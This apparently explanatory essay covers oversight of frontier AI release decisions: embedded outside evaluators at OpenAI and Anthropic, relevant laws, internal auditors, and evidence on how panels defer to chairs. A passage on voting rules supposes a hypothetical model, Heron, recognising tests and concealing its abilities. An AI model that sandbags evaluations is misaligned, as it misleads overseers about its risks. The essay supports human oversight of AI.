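Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records were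 outside the agreed scope and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The public will therefore not learn what Transluce finds about the internal model it is due to examine. The board's Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. This may be the most useful term in any of the agreements, because the committee can delay a release but relies on others to tell it when it should, and it will now have a source that does not answer to the chief executive.

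### Secrecy and the choice of reviewers

The companies have real reasons for confidentiality. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. But a reviewer may need to discuss a secret training method to explain a risk.

McCandlish gave a further reason after the November study, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so worsen the risk METR is worried about. This argument is persuasive for the methods themselves, but less so for estimates of the speed-up's size, which reveal much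 less about how to achieve it. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could report those estimates. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had commercial reasons to control such figures.

Some of this conflict may have technical solutions. Developers keep secrets from evaluators, and evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests of Google's models in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. Such methods suit tests with definite scores, but they would not help someone who needs to read old messages and ask why a team ignored a warning.

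Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on the gap between what Altman promised and what the company signed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that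 Altman had already publicly promised. The pilots may well find important faults, but their current terms do not deliver what Altman promised.

A more basic objection is that both companies choose their own reviewers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic published its terms a month later. They remove the veto, which addresses part of his argument but not his point about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose or remove its supervisors, and their demands are backed by law.

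### How independent are the embedded reviewers?

All the embedded reviewers have weak protections around appointment and removal. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce employees who may enter, though it says it screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anthropic's policy gives the LTBT a say over formal reviewers of Risk Reports, but the published terms for METR's embedded team do not include that protection.

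Outside reviewers' main advantage over any internal panel is that they report to their own organisations. METR has the most freedom to publish what it finds at Anthropic. The reviewers at OpenAI control their conclusions but not all of the evidence for them, so readers have to take more on trust.

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot. Money is therefore less of a concern than other ties, which are harder to rule out. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of those employees. Evaluators also need access to models to do their work, so a non-profit may soften its criticism in order to be invited back.

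METR's team at Anthropic has by far the best access to information. At OpenAI, each assessor sees only part of the company, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Even a reviewer that passed all four tests could only try to persuade the developer. If METR's six staff concluded that a new Claude model was too dangerous to sell, Anthropic's chief executive and RSO could read their findings, disagree and release it. The public embarrassment would be considerable for a company that advertises its caution, but it would come only after METR published.

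### Duties to describe and duties to act

A law can require a company to follow a particular procedure for approving models, or only to describe the procedure it uses. A company with a poor procedure can meet the second requirement by describing it honestly.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires large AI developers to describe their practices. Each must publish a framework explaining how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and what internal governance it has. The developer must then follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement for each new model, but the law does not require an independent audit.

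This approach makes promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployment, as thezvi reports. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that the company needs room to adapt, but a court could enforce only the weaker document.

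New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers replaced this ban with California's approach, which requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents promptly. Even under the ban, the developer would have made the first judgement of whether a risk was unreasonable.

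California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had private bodies designated by the state certify developers that chose to apply. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in a civil lawsuit, so a certifier could have withheld something valuable to the company, which METR cannot do. But developers would also have chosen among competing certifiers, which might have rewarded the most lenient ones.

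OpenAI has an obligation that other developers do not. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained twenty concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when making safety and security decisions. This duty is hard to enforce because a director who wants to launch a model for commercial reasons can usually find a reason connected with the mission.

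The European rules come closest to requiring a structure. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks and for giving assurance that the controls work, and they may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have done enough if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's RSO, who is also its chief science officer, would not qualify, though the company could give the role to someone else.

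Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. They can release a model without the evaluators' approval, but the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This regulatory power is the strongest outside power over releases in any of these regimes, though it works best on models already on the market.

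The main federal measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, the Associated Press reported. It provides for more structure than California's law does, but NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for these commitments, ITPro reports. Nobody has the legal power to decide whether such pilots amount to the audit that the Accord envisages. Amodei has argued since June that the government should be able to block releases.

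### Auditors and ethics boards inside the company

A company could gain some of the same benefits without waiting for outsiders or legislators. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that developers should have internal auditors, as large companies in other industries already do. These auditors are employees, but they are organisationally independent of senior management and report to the board. In the model Schuett uses, managers who run the work are the first line of defence against risk, specialists who advise and challenge them are the second, and auditors are the third, checking whether the other two are doing their jobs.

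Larkfield's auditor would check whether the testers' report on the broken filter reached the chief executive before the decision, whether the engineers completed the repair, and whether the filter was running everywhere people could use Heron. She would not estimate the risk from the model. Checking where the filter was running might have found the fault on Anthropic's contractor platforms months earlier.

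Schuett's main reasons for the proposal are that auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk than executives might, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that auditing adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last limit is serious because the field has few settled standards. For example, nobody yet has as firm an idea of a correct test for deception as accountants have of a correct ledger.

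In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier consider a board that could take part in the release decision. They ask what the board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should decide and whether its decisions should bind the company, and what resources it needs. These choices depend on one another. A veto means little if the chief executive can dissolve the board, so a board with a veto also needs a legal structure that protects it. Outside members are more independent of the company, but they need staff and access to confidential results to do more than react to a presentation. A company may also be reluctant to create a board that can block its releases, and such a board can make mistakes.

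An advisory board has less to lose by being wrong, but the company can ignore it. In 2022, most members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, Axon announced plans to use such drones to stop school shootings. The board had no power to order a pause, but its public objection led Axon to pause the project, and nine members resigned.

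## How do seniority and a chair's authority affect a panel's judgement?

A panel can have good evidence and competent members and still adopt its chair's opinion. Rank can cause this in three ways. Members may copy people who speak before them because they assume those people know more. They may keep quiet because disagreeing with a senior colleague is risky. Or the chair may steer the result by setting the agenda, choosing the order of speakers and summarising the discussion.

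Larkfield's five reviewers wrote down estimates ranging from 0.2 to 6 per cent for the risk from Heron. Suppose they had met without first writing down their estimates, and a chair who is also head of research had opened the meeting by putting the risk at 0.4 per cent.

The reviewer who leaned towards 3 per cent might decide that the chair has seen something she missed, and settle on 0.8 per cent. She is copying, but she sincerely believes the new figure. If copying is the problem, the result should depend on who speaks first, members with the weakest information should follow most, and the effect should disappear when nobody can see anyone else's vote. Members should then commit to a judgement before they hear the others.

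The reviewer at 6 per cent isn't persuaded, but he stays silent because the chair has a say in his promotion. One sign of this kind of silence is that people say one thing in the meeting and another to a friend afterwards. Voting at the same moment won't help him if a secretary then reads out how each person voted. He needs protection, such as a term of office that the chair can't cut short or a way to reach the board without going through her.

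A chair can steer a panel's decision without persuading or frightening anyone. She can ask whether anybody sees a reason to delay Monday's launch, instead of asking who should have access to Heron. She can call on the optimists first and report a three-to-two split to the chief executive as broad support. If she steers in this way, changing the wording, the speaking order or the summary should change the outcome but not the members' private opinions. The remedy is to take away some of these powers, for instance by having the members approve the summary.

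All three can produce the same unanimous recommendation, so the most useful studies are those that can tell them apart.

### Voting in turn at the FDA

The best evidence on copying comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, consults an advisory committee of outside experts in difficult cases. The members discuss the drug, usually for a day, and vote on questions such as whether it is safe, but their votes don't bind the agency. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another, in the order they sat. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chairman called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have generally voted at the same time by pressing electronic buttons, then stated their votes for the record.

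*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) used this change to measure copying, with data on 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. When members voted in turn, 48 per cent of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29 per cent when they voted simultaneously.

The later drugs may have been harder to judge, so that drop doesn't prove that anyone copied. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model in which each expert forms a private impression of the evidence. Some experts vote on that impression alone, and others also consider the votes already cast. The simultaneous votes show how often experts agree when they can't see one another's votes. The model tests for copying by looking at the order of the votes cast in turn. If 13 equally able experts judge independently and split nine to four, the four dissenting votes could fall anywhere in the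 sequence. If later votes tend to match the early majority, somebody is probably copying.

On this estimate, about half the experts took earlier votes into account, and about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were "herd votes", which would have gone the other way if the expert hadn't seen the earlier votes. The committees averaged about 13 members, so there was roughly one herd vote per question. One vote seldom changes the majority, but it can easily make a split vote unanimous. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees judging a drug that was equally likely to be good or bad, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9 to 25 per cent.

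Copying earlier votes can also be rational. Suppose each expert's own evidence is right four times in five, and the drug is equally likely to deserve a yes or a no. The first two experts vote yes, but the third has evidence that favours no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour by four, making them 16 to 1, and her own evidence divides them by four. The odds are still 4 to 1 in favour, so she votes yes. If the fourth expert realises that she would have voted yes whatever her evidence, he learns nothing from her vote and reasons in the same way. The committee can therefore reach a 13–0 result based on only two people's evidence, which gives the agency a far more confident answer than the evidence justifies.

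Temporary members were more prone to copying than regular ones, at 55 per cent against 38. Patient representatives copied least, although their own information was less precise than regular members', so weak information can't fully explain copying. Newham and Midjord did not measure deference to rank. They found no link between the order of voting and observable characteristics such as regular membership, so their estimate captures the influence of whoever happened to vote early. The effect may well be larger when the early voter is also the boss.

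### Did hidden votes change the discussion?

Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou dispute the importance of copying. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, they examined transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. They also found fewer unanimous votes after 2007, but they attribute much of the change to the discussion before the vote. When members all vote at once, they have to get information from their colleagues during the discussion, because they can't wait to hear others explain their votes before casting their own.

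To test this, they measured how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning. Discussions were more varied after the change, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent. The wider discussion accounted for a little over half of the fall in unanimity. Once Chan and Markou allowed for it, the remaining effect of the voting rule was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

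This doesn't refute Newham and Midjord. The remaining effect was almost as large as the part the discussion explained, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell whether it was real. The result does weaken Newham and Midjord's estimate, because they use the simultaneous votes as a baseline for how much experts agree without copying, and that baseline is less reliable if the discussions also changed in 2007. I wouldn't be surprised if both effects were at work.

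Chan and Markou also tracked drugs that committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. Companies later withdrew or discontinued, for safety or efficacy reasons, 6 of the 70 drugs reviewed under voting in turn and 5 of the 145 reviewed under simultaneous voting. Among drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of the 43 reviewed under voting in turn later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under simultaneous voting. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs under simultaneous voting, so they had not simply become stricter.

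In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan overstates the evidence by calling simultaneous decisions "more than twice as effective". The comparison of withdrawals is based on 11 drugs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for how long each drug had been on sale. The fall in boxed warnings remained significant after that adjustment. But every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there is no control group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. There is good evidence that simultaneous voting reduces false unanimity and promising evidence that it leads to safer drugs.

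False unanimity matters because the FDA tends to follow unanimous recommendations more often than divided ones. In Chan and Markou's data, it followed 97.4 per cent of unanimous recommendations, but only 81.8 per cent of those backed by a majority.

Speaking order influences a panel even when the votes are hidden. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee studied split votes on the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices, according to RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory professionals. Members later in the order were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. If members were simply copying earlier votes, late voters should have joined the majority, though the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would have been complete. One plausible explanation is that early speakers set the terms of the discussion and win over the undecided.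 If so, the committee's chair and executive secretary, who decide the seating at the FDA, have some influence over the result.

### Leaders who feel powerful, and groups without leaders

In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick tested what happens when a leader feels powerful. They put 106 students into 20 teams, each with a formal leader, for a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Each team member had different information about things like weather, health and supplies. The day before the climb, half the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time when they had controlled whether someone else got what they wanted. The other half did no writing exercise.

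Teammates estimated that the leaders who had written about power talked for 33 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the other leaders. An equal share in a team of five would be 20 per cent. Teammates also found the leaders who had written about power less open to suggestions, and these leaders' teams achieved 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

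In another experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Every member received the same 45 clues, but eight more were divided among them, so a team was unlikely to identify the culprit unless its members shared those clues. In some teams, one person wore a name tag marked "LEADER". Tost and colleagues report that a member who felt powerful harmed the team only if that member was also the formal leader, because teammates defer to a leader who talks a lot but not to an equal who does the same. The volunteers had no careers at stake and held back because the leader seemed uninterested, which suggests that a chair can silence a panel without threatening anyone.

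The effects are large for such a brief writing exercise, and 20 teams is a small sample. Harvard has also found that Francesca Gino committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies this, but the findings make an independent replication of this experiment more valuable.

Another experiment found much less evidence that leaders harm a group's decisions, but no evidence that they improve them. In *Leadership in Groups*, Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and John Morgan had students play central bankers who set interest rates, alone and in groups of four or eight, some with a designated leader. Blinder and Morgan expected leaders to help, but groups without one did as well or better. Groups outperformed individuals without taking longer to decide, and groups of eight did barely better than groups of four. According to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief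 economist may be inflated*, Morgan concluded that "a loosely led group may be the right strategy".

The two results can both be right because the comparisons differ. Blinder and Morgan compared groups that had a leader with groups that had none, whereas Tost and colleagues' Everest teams all had leaders, and those whose leader hadn't been thinking about power did reasonably well. Having the title of leader may therefore do little harm by itself. But a head of research who chairs Larkfield's panel also has plenty of reasons to feel powerful, and some reviewers will know things about Heron that she doesn't. Her position resembles that of the leaders whose Everest teams did badly.

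### Speaking for the record at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides a test of how newcomers behave when outsiders can read what they said. In 1993 its members learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used algorithms that sort words into topics to compare meetings before and after the change, and also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of their reputation left to build, so publication should affect them more, while anything else that changed in 1993 should affect both groups.

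Newcomers came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline. They also found conformity, as newcomers became less willing to debate what to do. The gain from discipline seems to have outweighed the loss from conformity on a measure of how far members influenced the later discussion.

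When a release panel records its discussions, a reviewer who knows that others will read her words may study the file more carefully, but she may also hesitate to contradict the chair. Conformity would probably be worse at Larkfield than at the Federal Reserve, because the reviewer's own managers might read the record the next morning, while the public read the Federal Reserve's records five years later.

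Open dissent has been rare at the Federal Reserve. Lacker (2024), in *Governance and Diversity*, notes that dissents by members of its Board of Governors virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, and that no voting member dissented between September 2020 and June 2022, although outside economists disagreed widely about policy. Low dissent can mean real agreement, and a count of votes can't show whether members agreed or kept their objections to themselves. But governors have 14-year terms, so long terms alone don't produce open disagreement.

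### Challenger: the objection that never reached the top

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, tried to stop the next day's launch. The forecast low was 18°F (−8°C), and the engineers feared that rubber seals called O-rings would fail in the cold. The company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, an engineer there, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he had inspected parts from the coldest earlier launch and found that a massive amount of hot gas had blown past the seals.

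NASA officials on the call did not accept the recommendation. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, they asked Thiokol for a reassessment and more data showing that temperature mattered, and Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. A senior Thiokol manager told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to put on his "management hat". The Online Ethics Center recounts that Lund had agreed with his engineers but reversed himself under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. Thiokol then recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

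The engineers spoke up and never changed their minds, so copying doesn't explain the decision to launch. One manager on the call did keep silent. The decision depended on who took part in the private discussion, on the question shifting from whether the launch was safe to whether the engineers could prove it wasn't, and on what was reported up the chain afterwards. The Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

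The engineers lacked a way to put their objection to the person who decided, so a sealed ballot among them would have changed nothing if the result had stayed in Utah.

### Discovery: the objection that did

By 2006, NASA officials who opposed a launch could put their objections on record. That June, NASA held a two-day review of whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Foam from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and some engineers worried that parts called ice-frost ramps could shed more foam. One engineering group wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go". Harwood reports in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*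 (2006) that they wrote their reasons by hand on the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the document that approves a launch.

Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled O'Connor and Scolese. He disagreed that the foam was a probable cause of catastrophe. He also had to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle retired in 2010, which he said would mean taking some risks with the programme, Spaceflight Now reported. If foam damaged Discovery, the crew could wait in the station for rescue. For that reason, O'Connor and Scolese said they did not oppose his decision, though they still thought NASA should redesign the ramps first.

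Their recorded votes changed who made the decision, though they did not stop the launch or get the ramps redesigned beforehand. O'Connor told reporters he had voted no-go partly to make sure the question went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Griffin therefore knew exactly what his two most senior technical advisers thought, and he had to give reasons for his decision. The record also distinguished the danger to the crew from the danger to the vehicle, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the danger to the vehicle.

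Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly. If foam destroyed the shuttle on one flight in 50, a single flight would still succeed 98 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one loss over 20 flights would be about one in three. Because Griffin's reasoning was recorded, others can examine it instead of judging him by the result.

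### What authority is good for

The 2006 decision also illustrates the best argument for authority, which is that one person is accountable. If Discovery had been lost, Congress and the public would have known to question Griffin, whereas committee members can each say they went along with the rest. An executive who must answer for a decision has a reason to ask awkward questions before making it.

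Senior people may also know more. On FDA panels, regular members had more precise information than consumer and patient representatives, and newcomers will often be right to give weight to a veteran's opinion. Chan and Markou found that discussions ranged more widely when members had sat together before, perhaps because people speak more freely among colleagues they know. A panel that replaced everyone each year to prevent deference would lose both advantages.

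A panel without a leader may also stall, because someone has to set the date, end the discussion and notice that nobody has mentioned the filter. Blinder and Morgan's leaderless groups managed well enough, but their members were students playing central bankers, with a short, well-defined task and no reason to obstruct it. A release panel may include people who would rather make no decision than the wrong one. OpenAI's rule that the chair settles disagreements prevents a deadlock.

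These are good arguments for having a chair and a single decision-maker, but much weaker ones for letting the chair speak first, write the only summary or control the other members' careers. Larkfield's chief executive could still make the final decision and be accountable for it without being in the room while the reviewers form their views.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Simultaneous voting has the strongest support, but FDA panel members vote after a long discussion, and the FDA studies did not measure the effect of collecting written judgements beforehand. Doing so should also reduce copying, since reviewers can't see each other's answers, and it records what each person thought before the chair spoke. A panel that collected written judgements and skipped the discussion would probably lose more than it gained. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a 2024 study of the FDA's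 panels, found that deliberation significantly improved accuracy, while changes to deliberation rules or membership did not uniformly help. Chan and Markou advise panels to share information freely and withhold verdicts until the vote.

Letting junior members speak first could plausibly help, because it stops them from copying the chair and the device panel's results suggest that early speakers have more influence. But none of the studies above compared panels in which juniors went first with ones in which they went last. Speaking first also doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of disagreeing, so a junior reviewer who already knows that the chair wants to launch can still conform.

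The easiest way to limit a chair's influence is to remind the chair that every member has something unique to contribute. When Tost and colleagues told leaders this in the laboratory, the leaders were more open to input and their teams did better, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Beware the Long-Winded Leader* describes. But chairs can easily forget a reminder. A chair who runs the meeting but has no vote and no stake in the launch would be a more durable safeguard against steering. The experiments didn't test that arrangement, though Blinder and Morgan's results suggest that a panel loses little by having a weaker chair.

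Fixed terms, and removal only by an outside body, are meant to make reviewers more willing to voice disagreement, because a reviewer has less to fear from a chair who can't dismiss her. The evidence that they work is thin. The FDA's regular members copied others less than its temporary members did, but they also had more experience, and the Federal Reserve's governors rarely dissented despite their long terms. Reviewers who are protected from dismissal may still stay silent to keep a friendship or win a promotion. An employee with a guaranteed seat on Larkfield's panel, for example, would still have a manager in her ordinary job.

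In 2006, recording dissent got an objection to the person in charge, but the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that publicity can make newcomers cautious. Larkfield could reduce this conflict by sending named objections to the chief executive and the board and publishing only the reasons. That seems sensible, but it is a guess based on two quite different institutions.

### From drugs, interest rates and shuttles to AI models

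AI developers can't easily produce this evidence themselves, because their panels cast too few votes. Newham and Midjord needed more than 10,000 votes to estimate copying among panel members. Larkfield's five reviewers would take almost 350 years to cast that many if they judged six models a year.

The FDA's committees are the closest match to an advisory release panel, because their members weigh technical evidence about a product and someone else decides. But their members don't work for the FDA. Chan and Markou point out that members of a permanent committee inside an organisation also have relationships and influence to protect. They may risk more by disagreeing, which could make a good voting rule more valuable or could lead people to game it. Copying is a further concern because voting in turn did especially badly in Newham and Midjord's model when each expert's information was imprecise,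 and tests of AI models are less settled than clinical trials.

Central bankers face much the same question several times a year and later see what happened to prices and jobs. Members of a release panel have fewer chances to learn which senior colleagues to trust, because they assess a new kind of model each time and may never find out whether their caution was necessary. The student experiments observed people working with strangers for an hour or two, so they are better evidence about who talks in a group than about who is afraid of losing a job.

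The shuttle cases have the most realistic pressures, with a launch date, a contractor anxious to please its customer and managers weighing delay against danger. But both became famous because something went wrong or someone objected, and nobody has a comparable record of the launches where deference did no harm, so they are better evidence of how an objection can get lost than of how often this happens.

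In 2006, O'Connor and Scolese could accept being overruled because the crew had the option of sheltering on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. If Larkfield runs Heron on its own servers, a reviewer who loses the argument can ask for a similar fallback, such as a limited launch and a promise to withdraw the model if the filter fails. If Larkfield publishes the weights, there is no fallback because it can't recall them, so the objection has to succeed before the release.

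## Should a release panel vote, and by what rule?

None of the seven developers compared above has published a voting rule for release decisions. A vote can settle disagreements among reviewers, but the same five opinions can lead to approval under one rule and refusal under another.

Suppose Larkfield's five reviewers have to say yes or no to a general release of Heron. Under simple majority, three yes votes approve it. A supermajority rule might require four, and unanimity requires all five, which gives each reviewer a veto. Larkfield could also let the majority decide but give one named member, such as the head of security, a veto. Or the chair could hear everyone's views and then decide alone.

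### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each member has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that members err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows (through odd sizes only, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and that probability approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this as the first and simplest of a family of results, which vary the type of choice, the voting procedure and the assumptions about individuals.

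If each of Larkfield's five reviewers judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, exactly three are right 31 per cent of the time, exactly four 36 per cent, and all five 17 per cent. A majority is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time. With eleven such reviewers, a majority would be right 92 per cent of the time.

The assumption that each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong may fail when it matters most. If Heron could recognise a test and conceal its abilities, each reviewer might be right only 40 per cent of the time. A majority of five would then be right only 32 per cent of the time, and adding more reviewers would lower that figure further.

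Release decisions also often have more than two options. Suppose two reviewers want a general release, two want to restrict Heron to vetted security firms, and one wants to hold it back. If the two who want a general release prefer a restricted launch to none, four of the five would accept a restricted launch. If the chair asked only about general release, it would lose three to two, and the chair might never learn of the support for a restricted launch.

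### How strict should the rule be?

A stricter rule lets through fewer dangerous models but holds back more safe ones. These figures are for a hypothetical panel of five independent reviewers, each of whom is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a model is safe or dangerous.

| Rule for approval | Safe model approved | Dangerous model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (three of five) | 84% | 16% |
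| Supermajority (four of five) | 53% | 3% |
| Unanimity | 17% | 0.2% |
| Majority, with a veto for one named member | 64% | 10% |
| Chair who follows only her own opinion | 70% | 30% |

If approval must be unanimous, a dangerous model gets through only if all five panel members wrongly approve it. But a company that held back five out of every six safe models would probably soon change the rule or stop consulting the panel.

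A chair who listens to the reviewers can do better than the figure in the last row. If she adopts the majority's view, she is right 84 per cent of the time, and she can beat the majority if she knows which reviewer is most accurate. Suppose one reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and the other four 60 per cent. A majority is then right 79 per cent of the time, so the chair should follow the best reviewer. If she mistakenly follows one of the others, she is right only 60 per cent of the time.

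The number of votes a company should require depends on how much risk it accepts and how common dangerous models are. Suppose one model in ten like Heron is dangerous, so the odds of danger start at 1 to 9. If reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time, each yes vote multiplies those odds by 3/7 and each no vote by 7/3. A 3–2 vote for release leaves a 4.5 per cent chance that Heron is dangerous, and a 4–1 vote leaves 0.9 per cent. Larkfield's limit is 1 per cent, so it should require four yes votes. If one model in five were dangerous, a 4–1 vote would leave a 1.9 per cent chance, and Larkfield would need a unanimous vote.

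Larkfield must also decide whether a model is released or held back when a vote falls short. If it required four votes to stop a release, instead of four to approve one, a dangerous model would get through 47 per cent of the time.

### When everyone reads the same report

Release panels are more likely to break the independence assumption than any other. If all five reviewers read the same evaluation report, a mistake in it can mislead all of them.

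Suppose each reviewer estimates a number, such as the share of attacks that Heron's filter will stop. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the number of independent reviewers who would be as informative as the panel.

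If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.5, five reviewers provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. Ten provide as much as 1.8, and no panel, however large, can exceed two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed such cases in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, though experts agree much more in some fields than in others. The loss comes from shared mistakes rather than from agreement itself, since people who are all correct also agree.

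The formula applies to averages of estimates and is only a rough guide to votes, which shared mistakes can harm even more. Suppose that half the time the report determines all five votes and points the right way 70 per cent of the time, and that the other half of the time the reviewers judge independently as before. Their votes then have a correlation of 0.5. The majority's accuracy falls modestly, from 84 to 77 per cent. But if release requires a unanimous vote, the chance that a dangerous model passes rises from 0.2 to 15 per cent, because one misleading report can lead all five reviewers to vote for release.

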